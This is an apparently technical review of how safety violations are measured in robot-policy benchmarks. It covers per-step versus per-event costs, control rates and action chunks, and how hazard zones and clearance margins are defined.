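In Safety-CHORES, Zhang and colleagues count violations in two ways. For corners and dangerous equipment, where a single step is enough to show a violation, each violating step adds 1 to the cost. For blind spots, fragile collections and critical points, where showing a violation takes a sequence of steps, the whole violating segment adds 1, counted at its final step.

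Cost is counted step by step, so a robot that gets wedged in a corner and pushes against the wall for 30 steps incurs a cost of 30, while one that sweeps a vase off a crowded shelf incurs a cost of 1. In an example log from the paper, a robot looking for a bed moves ahead into the same door twice in a row, and the log lists two accidents.

The limit of 1 applies to each segment, so a rollout with several segments can have a total cost above 1. The imitation-trained SPOC policy had average costs per rollout of 5.05 for blind spots, 7.45 for corners and 0.21 for fragile collections. Some of the gap between corners and fragile collections must arise because robots bump into walls more often than they upset shelves, but the counting rule widens it, and the published totals don't show by how much.

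The rule also affects what an improvement in the total means. Zhang and colleagues compared their safety-trained policy with FLaRe, a version of SPOC fine-tuned for task success alone. The total cost fell from 12.01 with FLaRe to 1.77 with the safety-trained policy, and corners and blind spots account for about 97% of the drop. The total does not show that the cost for dangerous equipment was higher in the safety-trained policy, at 0.065 against 0.020, though both numbers are small and the difference may be chance.

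The paper describes its rule for sequences as a first attempt. Charging the final step avoids having to decide by hand how much each earlier step contributed to the accident. But a learning algorithm then receives the cost after the mistake, and the paper leaves a better way of assigning it to future work. This delay isn't a problem for someone evaluating a finished policy, who could count events for every kind of violation.

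Counting events requires a rule for separating them, though. If the force on a shelf goes from 201 newtons to 199 and back to 201, the formula in the table gives two events, although an observer would see one contact. An evaluator can merge events separated by a short gap, but then has to choose how short the gap must be.

Results from Kwon and colleagues show that the choice between summing costs and counting violations can change which algorithm is judged safer. They report a cost and, separately, the number of times the robot entered a hazard or hit an obstacle. The two evidently measure different things, since one policy on the real robot had a cost of 12.6 and no violations. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25, one algorithm had an average cost of 14.6 and another 38.4, so only the first was within the limit. But the first had more violations per episode, 1.9 compared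 with 1.1 for the second.

### How long violations last

The 60-to-1 ratio between the two example rollouts is close to what happens in simulation. Fan and colleagues used step-by-step records of all 22,500 of their rollouts to measure how long each kind of violation lasted. For each kind, the table gives the median over the rollouts in which it occurred. A step is a twentieth of a second.

| Violation | Longest run, tabletop (steps) | Longest run, kitchen (steps) | Share of rollout, tabletop | Share of rollout, kitchen |
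|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Bystander object moved more than 5 mm | 42 | 47 | 31.1% | 19.6% |
| Held object tilted more than 15° | 24 | 57 | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Arm touching itself | 20 | 8 | 5.4% | 2.4% |

Hard contact ends almost at once, while a tilted or displaced object usually stays that way for a second or more. A plain sum of costs over the tabletop rollouts would therefore probably consist mostly of displacement, even though hard contact was slightly more common in them.

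Whether that is a fault depends on the hazard. A tilted cup can keep spilling for as long as it is tilted, so it is reasonable for a longer tilt to have a higher cost, and the same is true of a hand held near a hot pan. But when a robot pushes a salt shaker 6 millimetres, any harm happens at the moment of the push. Each further step that the shaker stays there adds 1 to the sum, although the robot has done nothing more to it.

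For displaced objects, the sum therefore measures how much of the rollout was left when the push occurred. A robot that nudges the shaker at step 100 of a 400-step rollout incurs a cost of 300, while the same nudge at step 390 incurs a cost of 10. A tenth of the kitchen rollouts with a displacement violation were in violation for at least 98% of their steps, so the object moved near the start.

This problem doesn't affect the main scores of Fan and colleagues, who record whether each rule was broken and how deep the worst violation was instead of using a sum. They argue that depth is more informative than duration for a blow lasting a few steps.

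A contact that lasts a single step might also be a quirk of the simulator. A stricter definition, which counts a violation only if the force stays above 200 newtons for at least two consecutive steps, removed 64% of the force violations on tabletops and 30% of those in kitchens. Among the fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90%, the share of unsafe rollouts fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. In the kitchen, the share of successes that were unsafe fell from 38–56% to 26–46%.

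The gap between success and safety therefore remains under the stricter definition, but that definition also misses some real violations. It would count no violation in rollout A, even though the arm hit a shelf with more than twice the permitted force. Real impacts are often brief too, so a filter that removes simulator noise will also remove some of them. Fan and colleagues kept peak force as their standard measure and used the two-step version as a check on it.

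### The longest unbroken run

A sum of 60 could come from one long violation or from 60 brief ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each trajectory $\tau$, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide it by the trajectory's length $l_\tau$. They take the largest result in a batch of trajectories $D$, and then average over batches:

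$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

In one example task, an agent has to get as close as it can to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area, where each step costs 1. Two example paths have similar total costs, but one goes deep into the area and stays for 8 consecutive steps, while the other keeps to the edge and stays for at most 3 in a row.

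Eckel and colleagues prefer the second path because a long stay in a forbidden area is more harmful than occasional violations, and because steps near the edge teach the agent more about where the edge is. The second reason applies only to an agent that is still learning. They designed EMCC to judge training, and because agents explore most at the beginning, they compute it separately for each third of a training run.

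An evaluator of a finished policy can still use the inner part of the formula, which divides the longest run in one rollout by the rollout's length. The result is 0.0025 for rollout A and 0.15 for rollout B. Unlike the sum and the cost rate, it would distinguish B from a rollout in which the cup wobbled past 15 degrees 60 separate times.

As a measure of severity, however, it works only when violating steps are roughly alike, as they are in the circle task. Across different hazards, it mostly reflects how long each kind of violation physically lasts, which is longer for tilting than for impacts (see the table of durations). It also counts only the longest violation, so a rollout with five 8-step violations scores the same as an equally long rollout with one. A single safe step in the middle of a long violation can halve the result.

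Taking the maximum over a batch also makes the score depend on batch size, because larger batches tend to have larger maxima. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, some algorithms collected ten or twenty episodes between updates and others collected one. If the researchers formed the EMCC batches the same way, the first group's scores would be higher even for equally safe behaviour.

### Time spent close to a violation

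All the figures so far, apart from exposure time, are zero for a robot that never crosses a threshold. Yet one robot may pass a hot pan with a wide berth while another skims past it for several seconds. Lyu and colleagues measure this difference with what they call risk exposure time. They count the steps at which at least one margin is below the upper edge of its warning zone:

$$\text{RET} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists k : q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k\right]$$

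Here $q_k(s_t)$ is the margin for hazard $k$ at step $t$, and $\epsilon_k$ is the width of that hazard's warning zone. A step counts once no matter how many hazards are close, whether the robot is near a violation or already in one.

The worked example is a rollout of lift_pot, a task in which a two-armed robot lifts a pot in a scene with a heat hazard. The robot completed the task, but at least one margin was in the warning zone or beyond it for 62% of the episode. Clearance to obstacles and edges was too small about 60% of the time, distance to the heat was too small about 40% of the time, and contact force was too high about 5% of the time. These add up to more than 62% because the robot was often close to two hazards at once.

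Only the clearance margin became negative, briefly, near the middle of the episode. The robot never entered the heated zone. An any-violation score would record one unsafe success but would not show that the arm had spent two fifths of the episode near a source of heat. The plain sum of violating steps would also be small, because the margin was negative for so few steps.

"At risk for 62% of the episode" is therefore a much weaker statement than "in violation for 62% of the episode", though the two are easy to confuse. Fan and colleagues count only steps in actual violation as exposure. In the example at the start, B's exposure is 100 steps if all at-risk steps count and 60 if only violations do.

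The lift_pot figures come from a single rollout, which Lyu and colleagues chose as an illustration. They leave exposure time out of their comparison of policies because they say cumulative cost gives a more stable ranking. Exposure time also depends heavily on the width of the warning zones, which they don't report. If the zones are wide enough, any robot working near a stove counts as at risk all the time.

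## Are costs comparable across control rates and action chunks?

A summed cost is added up over control steps, which have no standard length. Suppose three robots make the same motion, in which the gripper spends 1.5 seconds in a forbidden area above a stove. They differ only in control rate, the number of control steps per second, given in hertz (Hz). Each step inside the area costs 1, and the cost budget is 25.

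| Control rate | Step length | Summed cost | Within a budget of 25? | Cost × step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 15 | Yes | 1.5 s |
| 20 Hz | 0.05 s | 30 | No | 1.5 s |
| 50 Hz | 0.02 s | 75 | No | 1.5 s |

All three grippers spend the same amount of time over the stove, but only the robot with the lowest control rate stays within budget. If each control step over the stove adds a cost of 1, a budget of 25 allows 2.5 seconds there at 10 Hz and half a second at 50 Hz.

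### Charging by the second

The repair is to multiply each per-step cost by the length of its step, $\Delta t_t$, before adding:

$$C_{\text{time}} = \sum_t c_t\,\Delta t_t$$

If $c_t$ is always 0 or 1, the result is in violation-seconds, and all three robots score 1.5. An evaluator can make this correction after the run if the log includes the step length. Fan and colleagues require the step length in every trajectory record that a new benchmark passes to their scoring software.

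The cost per step doesn't depend on the control rate either. If each rollout lasts 20 seconds, the robots are in violation for 15 of 200 steps, 30 of 400 and 75 of 1,000, which is 7.5% in each case. But if a robot idles after the violation, this share falls while the number of violation-seconds stays the same.

Violation-seconds work badly for impacts, however. Suppose an arm strikes a shelf and the force stays above its threshold for 4 milliseconds. If the software records a cost of 1 for each step in which the force exceeds the threshold, the blow normally costs 1 at all three control rates, which is sensible. Multiplying by the step length makes the cost depend on the control rate, giving 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 violation-seconds.

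The blow also adds almost nothing to the total. At 50 Hz, 75 such blows would add only as much as one pass over the stove. It is better to count impacts as events, measure lasting violations in seconds, and publish the two figures separately. Both figures are useful if an arm hits a shelf and then leans on it.

### Limits and discounts set per step

The violation threshold can have the same fault as the sum. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) monitored two policies on a simulated block-pushing task with a speed limit of 30 pixels per step. That limit would allow 300 pixels per second at 10 Hz and 1,500 at 50 Hz, so a robot could satisfy it without slowing down if its control rate were raised. The limit therefore has no physical meaning without the control rate, but the comparison between the two policies still holds because they were tested under identical settings.

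Fan and colleagues avoid this in their diagnostics for smooth motion, which don't affect their safety scores. They divide by the step length to get speed, by its square to get acceleration and by its cube to get jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The division matters most for jerk. Without it, the same smooth motion would appear to have about 125 times less jerk at 50 Hz than at 10 Hz.

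A discount factor also has a hidden time scale. With a factor of 0.99 per step, the weights on future costs add up to $1/(1-0.99)$, or 100 steps' worth. The calculation therefore looks roughly 10 seconds ahead at 10 Hz and 2 seconds ahead at 50 Hz. A spill five seconds into a rollout has a weight of 0.61 on the slower robot and 0.08 on the faster one. To keep the time scale fixed, the discount has to change with the step length:

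$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma_{\text{old}}^{\,\Delta t_{\text{new}}/\Delta t_{\text{old}}}$$

A per-step discount factor of 0.99 at 10 Hz is equivalent to about 0.998 at 50 Hz if the discounting per second stays the same. This adjustment matters mainly when a training algorithm or a formal budget uses the discounted sum of costs.

### How an action chunk works

Many VLA policies output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, instead of choosing a new action at every control step. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before querying the policy again. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han et al., 2026) describes this cycle using the prediction horizon $H$, the number of actions the policy outputs, and the execution horizon $s$, the number the robot executes.

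Suppose a robot runs at 20 Hz with $H = 20$ and $s = 10$. At the start, the policy receives the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, and outputs 20 actions, enough for one second. The robot executes the first ten, which takes half a second, and discards the rest. The policy then receives new images and outputs another 20.

In synchronous execution, the robot waits while the policy computes the next chunk. In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps executing the actions in the old chunk, so the first few actions of the new chunk may be out of date by the time it is ready.

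Chunk lengths differ even for a single model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA model π0.5 for two simulated benchmarks with moving objects. It worked best with one-second chunks on both, which meant 25 actions at 25 Hz on one and 30 actions at 30 Hz on the other. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for safety, and their version outputs ten actions at a time, or half a second at 20 Hz. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading policies execute as much as 0.5 to 1 second of motion between queries.

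Changing the control rate of a chunked policy can also change the robot's speed. Suppose a chunk contains 30 successive positions inside the area above the stove. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to execute them at 20 Hz and one second at 30 Hz. The summed cost is 30 at both rates, but the violation-seconds fall from 1.5 to 1. The gripper also moves 50% faster at 30 Hz, so it would hit an obstacle harder.

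Changing the action rate can greatly affect success. Li and colleagues had a real arm pick cubes from a moving conveyor belt and raised the action rate from 20 to 30 Hz. On the fast belt, the success rate of one method, which smooths the joins between chunks, rose from 13% to 93%. Each setting had only 15 trials, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Converting costs to seconds puts them in the same unit, but a test at 20 Hz still can't replace a test of the same policy at 30 Hz.

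### What the policy can correct in mid-chunk

Between queries, the policy can't respond to anything new. The motor controllers still correct small errors in following the commanded path, and a safety filter may block an action, but the path itself comes from an old image. If a hand enters that path just after the camera image, the longest delay before the policy's commands can reflect it is

$$s\,\Delta t + \ell,$$

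where $\ell$ is the time the policy takes to compute a chunk. With one second of executed actions and 0.2 seconds of computing, the delay can reach 1.2 seconds, or 24 control steps at 20 Hz. With five executed actions, it can reach 0.45 seconds, or nine steps. A long run of violating steps may therefore come from one decision that the policy had no opportunity to revise.

The later actions in a chunk are the most likely to be wrong. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) attributes this to unpredictable physics. If an object slips or a push is slightly off, the robot is no longer in the situation the chunk was planned for, and the remaining actions may not be the ones the policy would now choose.

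Some systems allow corrections within a chunk. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) describes methods that leave the main policy unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions. Zeng and colleagues note that such fast add-ons typically receive fewer observations than the main policy and remain tied to its output, so they can make only local refinements. An add-on might ease a gripper off a shelf edge, but it probably couldn't plan a new route around a hand.

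More frequent queries don't always help, either. On the conveyor task, Li and colleagues found that one training checkpoint did best executing five actions per query, while a later one did best with 15. The later checkpoint barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent queries made it repeat that slow start. Each new chunk can also begin away from where the last one ended, which makes the robot jerk. A cost for jerky motion could therefore rise as queries become more frequent, even while the robot gets better at avoiding a moving hand.

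Zeng and colleagues argue that long execution horizons mostly compensate for policies' short memories. Human demonstrators use what they remember, while many policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, and a long chunk lets a policy carry a plan through. When the team gave policies a long enough history, the ones that queried most often performed best. If developers adopt this approach, the query rate will rise, and any cost that depends on it will change.

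### Where the software records the cost

An evaluator can record costs at each policy query, control step or physics step. A physics step is the interval at which a simulator updates positions and forces, and it is much shorter than a control step. The table compares these three options for the 1.5-second intrusion and the 4-millisecond impact, assuming one-second chunks executed in full, a control rate of 20 Hz and a physics step of 2 milliseconds.

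| When a cost of 1 is recorded | 1.5-second intrusion | 4-millisecond impact |
|---|---|---|
| Once per chunk, if any violation occurred during it | 2 or 3 | Usually 1 |
| At each query, if the robot is in violation at that instant | 1 or 2 | Usually 0 |
| At each control step, if any violation occurred during it | 30 or 31 | Usually 1 |
| At each control step, if the robot is in violation at that instant | 30 | Usually 0 |
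| At each physics step | 750 | 2 |

The per-chunk cost of the same intrusion depends on when it begins within a chunk. If it starts 0.2 seconds into a chunk, it ends 0.7 seconds into the next one and costs 2. If it starts 0.8 seconds into a chunk, it fills the next chunk and runs into a third, so it costs 3. Checking only at the instant of each query is worse, because a robot could spend 0.9 seconds over the stove between two queries and incur no cost.

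Converting to seconds doesn't fix the per-chunk cost, which would come to 2 or 3 seconds for an intrusion of 1.5 seconds. Conversion is even harder if the execution horizon varies. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) presents a method that executes more actions per query while the arm is reaching and fewer while it is grasping or placing an object. A cost recorded per query would then weigh a second of grasping more heavily than a second of reaching, because the policy is queried more often during grasping.

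Time can also pass without a control step. Zeng and colleagues point out that simulated experiments usually leave out the policy's computing time, because the simulator advances only when the policy has supplied an action. If the simulator logs 1.5 seconds over the stove, a real robot that waits 0.2 seconds between one-second chunks would stay there for 1.7 or 1.9 seconds, depending on whether the intrusion spans one wait or two.

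Moving hazards widen this gap, since a simulated person who freezes whenever the policy computes is easier to avoid than a real one. In Li and colleagues' conveyor tests, with ten actions per query, the synchronous policies succeeded in only 20% of trials and the asynchronous ones in 60 to 75%. The objects kept moving while the synchronous robot waited.

### Short impacts in a simulator

Recording at every physics step captures everything the simulator computes, but the length of the step affects the force. Suppose a part of the arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms hits a shelf at 0.3 metres per second and stops. The average force multiplied by the stopping time equals the lost momentum, 0.6 newton-seconds. If the simulator stops the arm within one 2-millisecond step, the average force is 300 newtons. With a 5-millisecond step, it is 120 newtons, which is below a 200-newton threshold.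 If a real collision lasted 1 millisecond, the average force would be 600 newtons.

Real simulators may spread a contact over several steps, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their results. Their physics engine, MuJoCo, resolves contact once per step, which smooths brief impacts with high peaks. They also define the recorded force as the largest across relevant pairs of touching bodies, which differs from the largest across physics steps within a control step.

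The two-step force test from the previous section, which removed 64% of force violations on tabletops and 30% in kitchens, also changes which policy looks safest. Fan and colleagues ranked the policies by three safety scores on each of five task suites, and the top policy stayed the same in only seven of the 15 rankings. The broad finding that measuring success alone misses unsafe behaviour still holds under the test, so it is more robust than any claim about which policy is safest.

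The two-step test is also specific to 20 Hz. Two steps last 200 milliseconds at 10 Hz and 40 milliseconds at 50 Hz. If the software reads the force once per step, a contact lasting 70 milliseconds gives three or four high readings at 50 Hz and counts as a violation. At 10 Hz it gives at most one and doesn't count. A test that other evaluators could reuse would set the minimum duration in milliseconds and read the force often enough to measure it.

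### Steps that have no duration

In Safety-CHORES, the household benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, a step is one action, not a fixed amount of time. The robot chooses from 20 discrete actions, which include moving its base 20 centimetres, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, moving its arm 2 or 10 centimetres, and picking something up. Declaring a subtask complete also takes one step, although nothing moves. A real robot might need a second for the 20-centimetre move and several seconds for the pickup, but the benchmark counts each as one step.

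The limit of 600 steps per episode is therefore a limit on decisions, and the discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 decisions. The size of the actions also affects the cost. A robot that scrapes along 40 centimetres of wall incurs a cost of 2 if it moves 20 centimetres at a time, but would incur 8 if it moved 5 centimetres at a time.

Costs remain comparable between policies that use the same actions. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* reports that one unmodified policy had a mean cost of 7.97 over 92 steps on the navigation task, or about one unit of cost for every 12 actions. That rate can fairly be compared with another policy's rate on the same task. But converting it to violation-seconds would require assigning a duration to every action, and comparing it with a cost from a 20 Hz manipulation benchmark would be meaningless. Cost per metre travelled would be easier to compare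 across navigation benchmarks.

### What a report has to state

Li and colleagues recommend reporting the age of the observation behind each action, whether new actions arrive in time, and how smoothly chunks join, alongside success. To make costs comparable as well, a report needs to give:

- the control rate and the simulator's physics step;
- how often the software records a cost, and whether it uses the state at that instant or the worst moment since the last record;
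- how many actions the policy predicts and how many the robot executes per query, and whether the clock keeps running while the policy computes;
- budgets for lasting violations, minimum durations and discount time scales in seconds;
- for discrete actions, the size of each action and how often the robot used it.

With a time-stamped log, other researchers can recompute a summed cost using seconds as the unit, or merge neighbouring violations into events. The log misses any impact that falls between two readings, so software that records forces at each control step should also save the highest force from the physics steps in between.

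## How is a hazard zone drawn, and how wide should its margin be?

To count the steps or seconds a robot spends in violation, an evaluator needs a boundary where the violation begins. The simplest such boundary is the hazard in Safety Gym, a circle on the floor. The robot can drive across it, and the only consequence is a cost for the steps it spends inside.

Even when the hazard zone is a simple circle, its designer has to choose which part of the robot must be inside it to incur a cost. Suppose the circle has a radius of 20 centimetres and the robot is a disc with a radius of 10 centimetres. If the software tests only the robot's centre, nearly half of the robot can be inside the circle before any cost begins. If it tests for contact with any part of the body, the cost begins when the robot's centre is 30 centimetres from the middle of the circle, so the area the centre has to avoid is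 2.25 times as large as in the first case.

A hazard zone can easily fail to account for the robot's own width. In one of *ShieldVLA*'s simulated tasks, a wheeled robot incurs a cost whenever its distance to a cylindrical obstacle is below 0.6 metres, which is also the cylinder's radius. The software apparently measures from the middle of the cylinder to a single point on the robot, so the robot's edge can be well inside the obstacle without incurring a cost.

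The 0-or-1 indicator that Ray and colleagues used also ignores depth, so a robot incurs the same cost for one step just inside the edge of a circle as for one step at its centre.

### Hand, arm or carried object

An arm has more parts to test than a disc. Suppose a robot reaches across a table for a spoon, past a lit candle. The hand passes 6 centimetres from the flame, but the elbow goes through it. If the software tests only the hand, it records a clearance of 6 centimetres and no cost.

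Lyu and colleagues' written definition of a heat violation in ForesightSafety-VLA covers only the end-effector (the hand or gripper) or an object entering a heated zone, so it leaves out the elbow. The elbow might still incur a cost under their separate rule on clearance to obstacles, if that rule covers the elbow and the scene lists the candle as an obstacle.

Designers of safety filters, which alter a robot's commands before it moves, face the same choice. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) enclosed only the end-effector in a protective shape. They attribute some of the remaining collisions to the unguarded parts of the arm but don't say how many. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) covered the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and found that this prevented collisions that guarding the end-effector alone did not. This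 coverage would still miss the elbow in the flame, because the elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid.

Another method is to test a row of points along the arm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast simulated benchmark modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium, does this for a flat two-link arm that has to avoid hazards in its workspace. If the points are 5 centimetres apart and a flame is 2 centimetres wide, the arm can cross the flame between two points and incur no cost.

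The developers of a benchmark also have to decide whether a carried object entering a hazard zone counts as a violation. A paper towel hanging from the gripper can catch fire while every part of the robot stays clear. In a CRAX task where the robot pushes a block to a goal, only the robot incurs a cost for entering hazards, and the block passes through them freely. That rule is reasonable for a block but would miss the paper towel. When Cui and colleagues generated the demonstrations for LIBERO-Safety, the motion planner had to keep both the robot and anything it was holding out of every obstacle.

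### The shape of the zone

Circles and spheres are quick to test because the software only compares one distance with a radius, but they fit most household objects badly. A box fits a carton better, and a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles, can follow the handle of a mug. A mesh is practical in a simulator, which already has the exact shape of every object, but a real robot has to estimate the shape from camera images and usually sees only part of the object.

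Both filters use ellipsoids as a compromise. Hu and colleagues compute the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the visible points of an obstacle. For a cubic carton with 10-centimetre sides, the smallest enclosing ellipsoid is a sphere that touches the corners and extends about 3.7 centimetres beyond the middle of each face. Adding a 2-centimetre margin to this shape therefore requires a clearance of about 5.7 centimetres at the middle of each face and 2 centimetres at the corners.

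The estimate can also be too small. To remove stray measurements, Hu and colleagues discard the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud before fitting the ellipsoid. On a mug or a pan, those points may include the handle. Hu and colleagues list such overly aggressive filtering as one cause of the remaining collisions.

When a hazard moves, its zone has to move with it. In LIBERO-Safety, an obstacle can travel back and forth along a line or around a circle, and the simulator provides its position at each step. On a real robot, the zone's position is always somewhat out of date. Agarwal's system measures the hazard's movement every five control steps, or about every quarter of a second. In the simulated tests, the hazard moved at 50 millimetres per second, so it could travel 12.5 millimetres between measurements. The system also keeps its initial estimate of the hazard's shape and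 orientation, so it would misplace the edges of a long object that turned.

### Entry, contact or displacement

Evaluators also differ on whether a violation begins when the robot enters a zone, touches an object or moves it.

LIBERO-Safety detects violations by contact, which the physics engine reports for every pair of touching bodies. If any link of the robot touches an object that is protected in the task file, even lightly, the software ends the rollout. A task file can also forbid contact between two objects, such as a carried bowl and a bottle of perfume, or limit the force that the gripper applies to a simulated hand. Cui and colleagues describe the first rule as keeping a "strict collision-free margin", but it applies only at contact, so the required clearance is zero and a robot can pass a millimetre from a protected object without breaking the rule.

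SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks, reports the share of "strictly collision-free" episodes. According to Agarwal, its released code counts a collision when the obstacle's summed displacement exceeds 1 millimetre. A touch that leaves the obstacle in place therefore does not count, while a push passed on through another object does. SafeVLA-Bench sets its limit at 5 millimetres, so it would not count a 3-millimetre nudge that SafeLIBERO treats as a collision.

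The table applies four rules to the robot whose elbow crosses the flame. The candle stays upright and the arm never touches the wax.

| A violation begins when | Result for the candle | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| the hand enters the zone | No violation | The rest of the arm, and anything the hand carries |
| any part of the arm enters the zone | Violation | Carried objects, unless the software adds them to the arm |
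| the robot touches the object | No violation, unless the simulator treats the flame as solid | Heat, and damage caused through another object |
| the object moves more than 1 mm | No violation | Heat, and contact with anything heavy or fixed |

Measuring contact and displacement works well for a vase, because a robot can't easily break it without touching it, directly or through something else. Heat, sharp edges and people need a hazard zone, because harm or the risk of it begins before contact.

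### Signed margins and warning bands

For a hazard zone, the signed margin is the distance $d$ between the robot and the hazard, minus the clearance $w$ that the evaluator requires:

$$q = d - w.$$

People often call $w$ a margin as well, which invites confusion. A wider required clearance lowers $q$ for the same motion.

The warning zone that Lyu and colleagues use is the band where $0 \le q < \epsilon$. The cost begins at its outer edge and keeps rising once $q$ is negative:

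$$c(s_t) = g\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon - q(s_t))\big)$$

The function $g$ increases as the robot goes further into the band. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 per centimetre.

Suppose a gripper passes a hot pan, staying 3 centimetres away for 20 steps. The table shows the result for three required clearances, with a warning band 2 centimetres wide.

| Required clearance | Margin | State | Cost over 20 steps | Cost if only violations count, at 1 per step |
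|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 3 cm | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm | 1 cm | Warning | 20 | 0 |
| 5 cm | −2 cm | Violation | 80 | 20 |

The motion is identical in every row. If an evaluator reports only that the gripper "entered the hazard zone", that result mostly reflects the choice of a 5-centimetre margin.

Because the cost begins inside the warning band, the total does not measure violation alone. With the same band, a robot that spends 60 steps 1 centimetre short of the limit incurs a cost of 60 without violating it, while a robot that goes 2 centimetres past the limit for five steps incurs a cost of only 20. Lyu and colleagues therefore record separately whether a rollout contained any violation, and a reader needs both figures.

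### Should deeper entry cost more?

The same question arises inside the zone. Tomilin and colleagues use several answers in one benchmark. For a round hazard that the robot can pass through, the cost at each step is proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{r}\right),$$

where $d$ is now the distance to the hazard's centre and $r$ is its radius. The cost is 0 at the rim and reaches its maximum at the centre. For a square hazard, the full cost applies everywhere inside. In a task where a walking robot has to avoid patches on its path, the cost is the square of the expression above, measured at the foot that is deepest in the patch.

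For example, suppose a circle has a radius of 20 centimetres and all weights are 1. One robot spends ten steps near the rim, 18 centimetres from the centre, while another spends a single step at the centre.

| Cost at each step | Ten steps near the rim | One step at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 anywhere inside | 10 | 1 |
| Proportional to depth | 1 | 1 |
| Square of depth | 0.1 | 1 |

The robot near the rim looks ten times worse under the first rule and ten times better under the last. The right rule depends on the hazard. Around a heat source, cost should grow with depth because the middle is hotter than the edge. For an open stairwell, a binary cost makes more sense because any robot that goes over the edge will fall.

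Dividing by the radius gives an intrusion of the same depth a higher cost in a smaller circle. A 2-centimetre intrusion has a cost of 0.1 in a circle with a 20-centimetre radius and 0.4 in one with a 5-centimetre radius. An evaluator who cares about the physical distance should divide by a fixed length instead.

Graded costs also change how long a policy can stay in a hazard without exceeding its budget. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its episodic cost is below 25 on every task. With a weight of 1, that allows just under 25 steps inside a square hazard, or nearly 250 near the rim of the round one above. Even an algorithm that ignored costs finished within the budget on the easiest versions of the walking task and of another in which a humanoid has to stay under a low ceiling. In both tasks, the cost depends on depth. The scale of the cost may not be the only reason for this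 result, but passing either test is little evidence that a policy is cautious.

### States from which a violation can't be avoided

All the definitions so far depend on where the robot is, and none on how fast it is moving. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, uses a different definition: a state is unsafe if no sequence of actions can any longer prevent a violation. *ShieldVLA* writes this as a value function,

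$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

where $\ell$ is the signed margin and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. For each possible policy $\pi$, the formula finds the worst discounted margin on the way, and then it takes the policy for which that worst value is highest. If $V$ is negative, every policy eventually leads to a violation. The discount shrinks later margins but can't change their sign.

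An arm moving straight towards a glass at 0.5 metres per second needs at least 12.5 centimetres to stop if it can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. If it can't swerve, a collision is already certain when it is 10 centimetres from the glass, even though the ordinary margin is still positive. The same arm at rest 1 centimetre from the glass is safe by this definition, although it would violate a required clearance of 2 centimetres.

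The unsafe region therefore extends farther ahead of a faster robot, and for a stationary robot it is only the hazard itself. It also grows with delay. If the policy is committed to another half-second of actions from its current chunk, the arm travels 25 centimetres before it can brake, and the region extends to 37.5 centimetres.

In one of *ShieldVLA*'s test environments, a simulated car drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its tightest turn has a radius of about 0.55 units, more than twice the radius of the obstacles, so it must start turning early. The learned safe region shrinks for headings that point at an obstacle, as the theory predicts.

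This definition has gaps too. It counts a state as safe if some policy could still avoid the violation, even though the policy under test might not. A robot that rushes at a glass and brakes at the last possible moment never enters an unsafe state. The definition also depends on every choice made in defining $\ell$. If $\ell$ measures only the distance from hand to candle, the reachability value also leaves out the elbow.

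Calculating $V$ exactly requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. *ShieldVLA* instead trains a neural network to estimate it, using margins that a vision-language model infers from camera images. These labels are unreliable near contact. In a check on 160 simulated positions, the best setup told unsafe frames from safe ones about 61% of the time in the difficult cases just before contact, where guessing would achieve 50%. Such an estimate may still help in training, where it determines whether an update is meant to improve task performance or restore safety, but it is a poor basis for scoring someone else's policy. *ShieldVLA*'s own cost figures count actual violations instead of using the estimate.

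### How position error should set the width

In a simulator, the software knows every position exactly, so the required clearance can reflect the hazard alone: zero for a vase, a few centimetres for a flame. On real hardware, part of the clearance has to cover measurement error. A cautious estimate adds the worst cases:

$$w_{\text{error}} = e_{\text{robot}} + e_{\text{hazard}} + v\,\tau$$

The first two terms are the largest errors in the measured positions of the robot and the hazard, $v$ is the hazard's speed, and $\tau$ is the time since its position was last measured.

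Suppose the arm's position is accurate to 5 millimetres and the camera locates the hazard to within 15. If the hazard moves at 50 millimetres per second and the measurement is a quarter of a second old, as in Agarwal's simulated tests, the worst-case errors add up to 32.5 millimetres. The arm could then be touching the hazard when the measured clearance is 30 millimetres. The first two figures are illustrations, and an evaluator should measure them on the actual robot, for example by touching markers at known positions. Adding worst cases is pessimistic when the errors are independent, since they rarely all point the same way.

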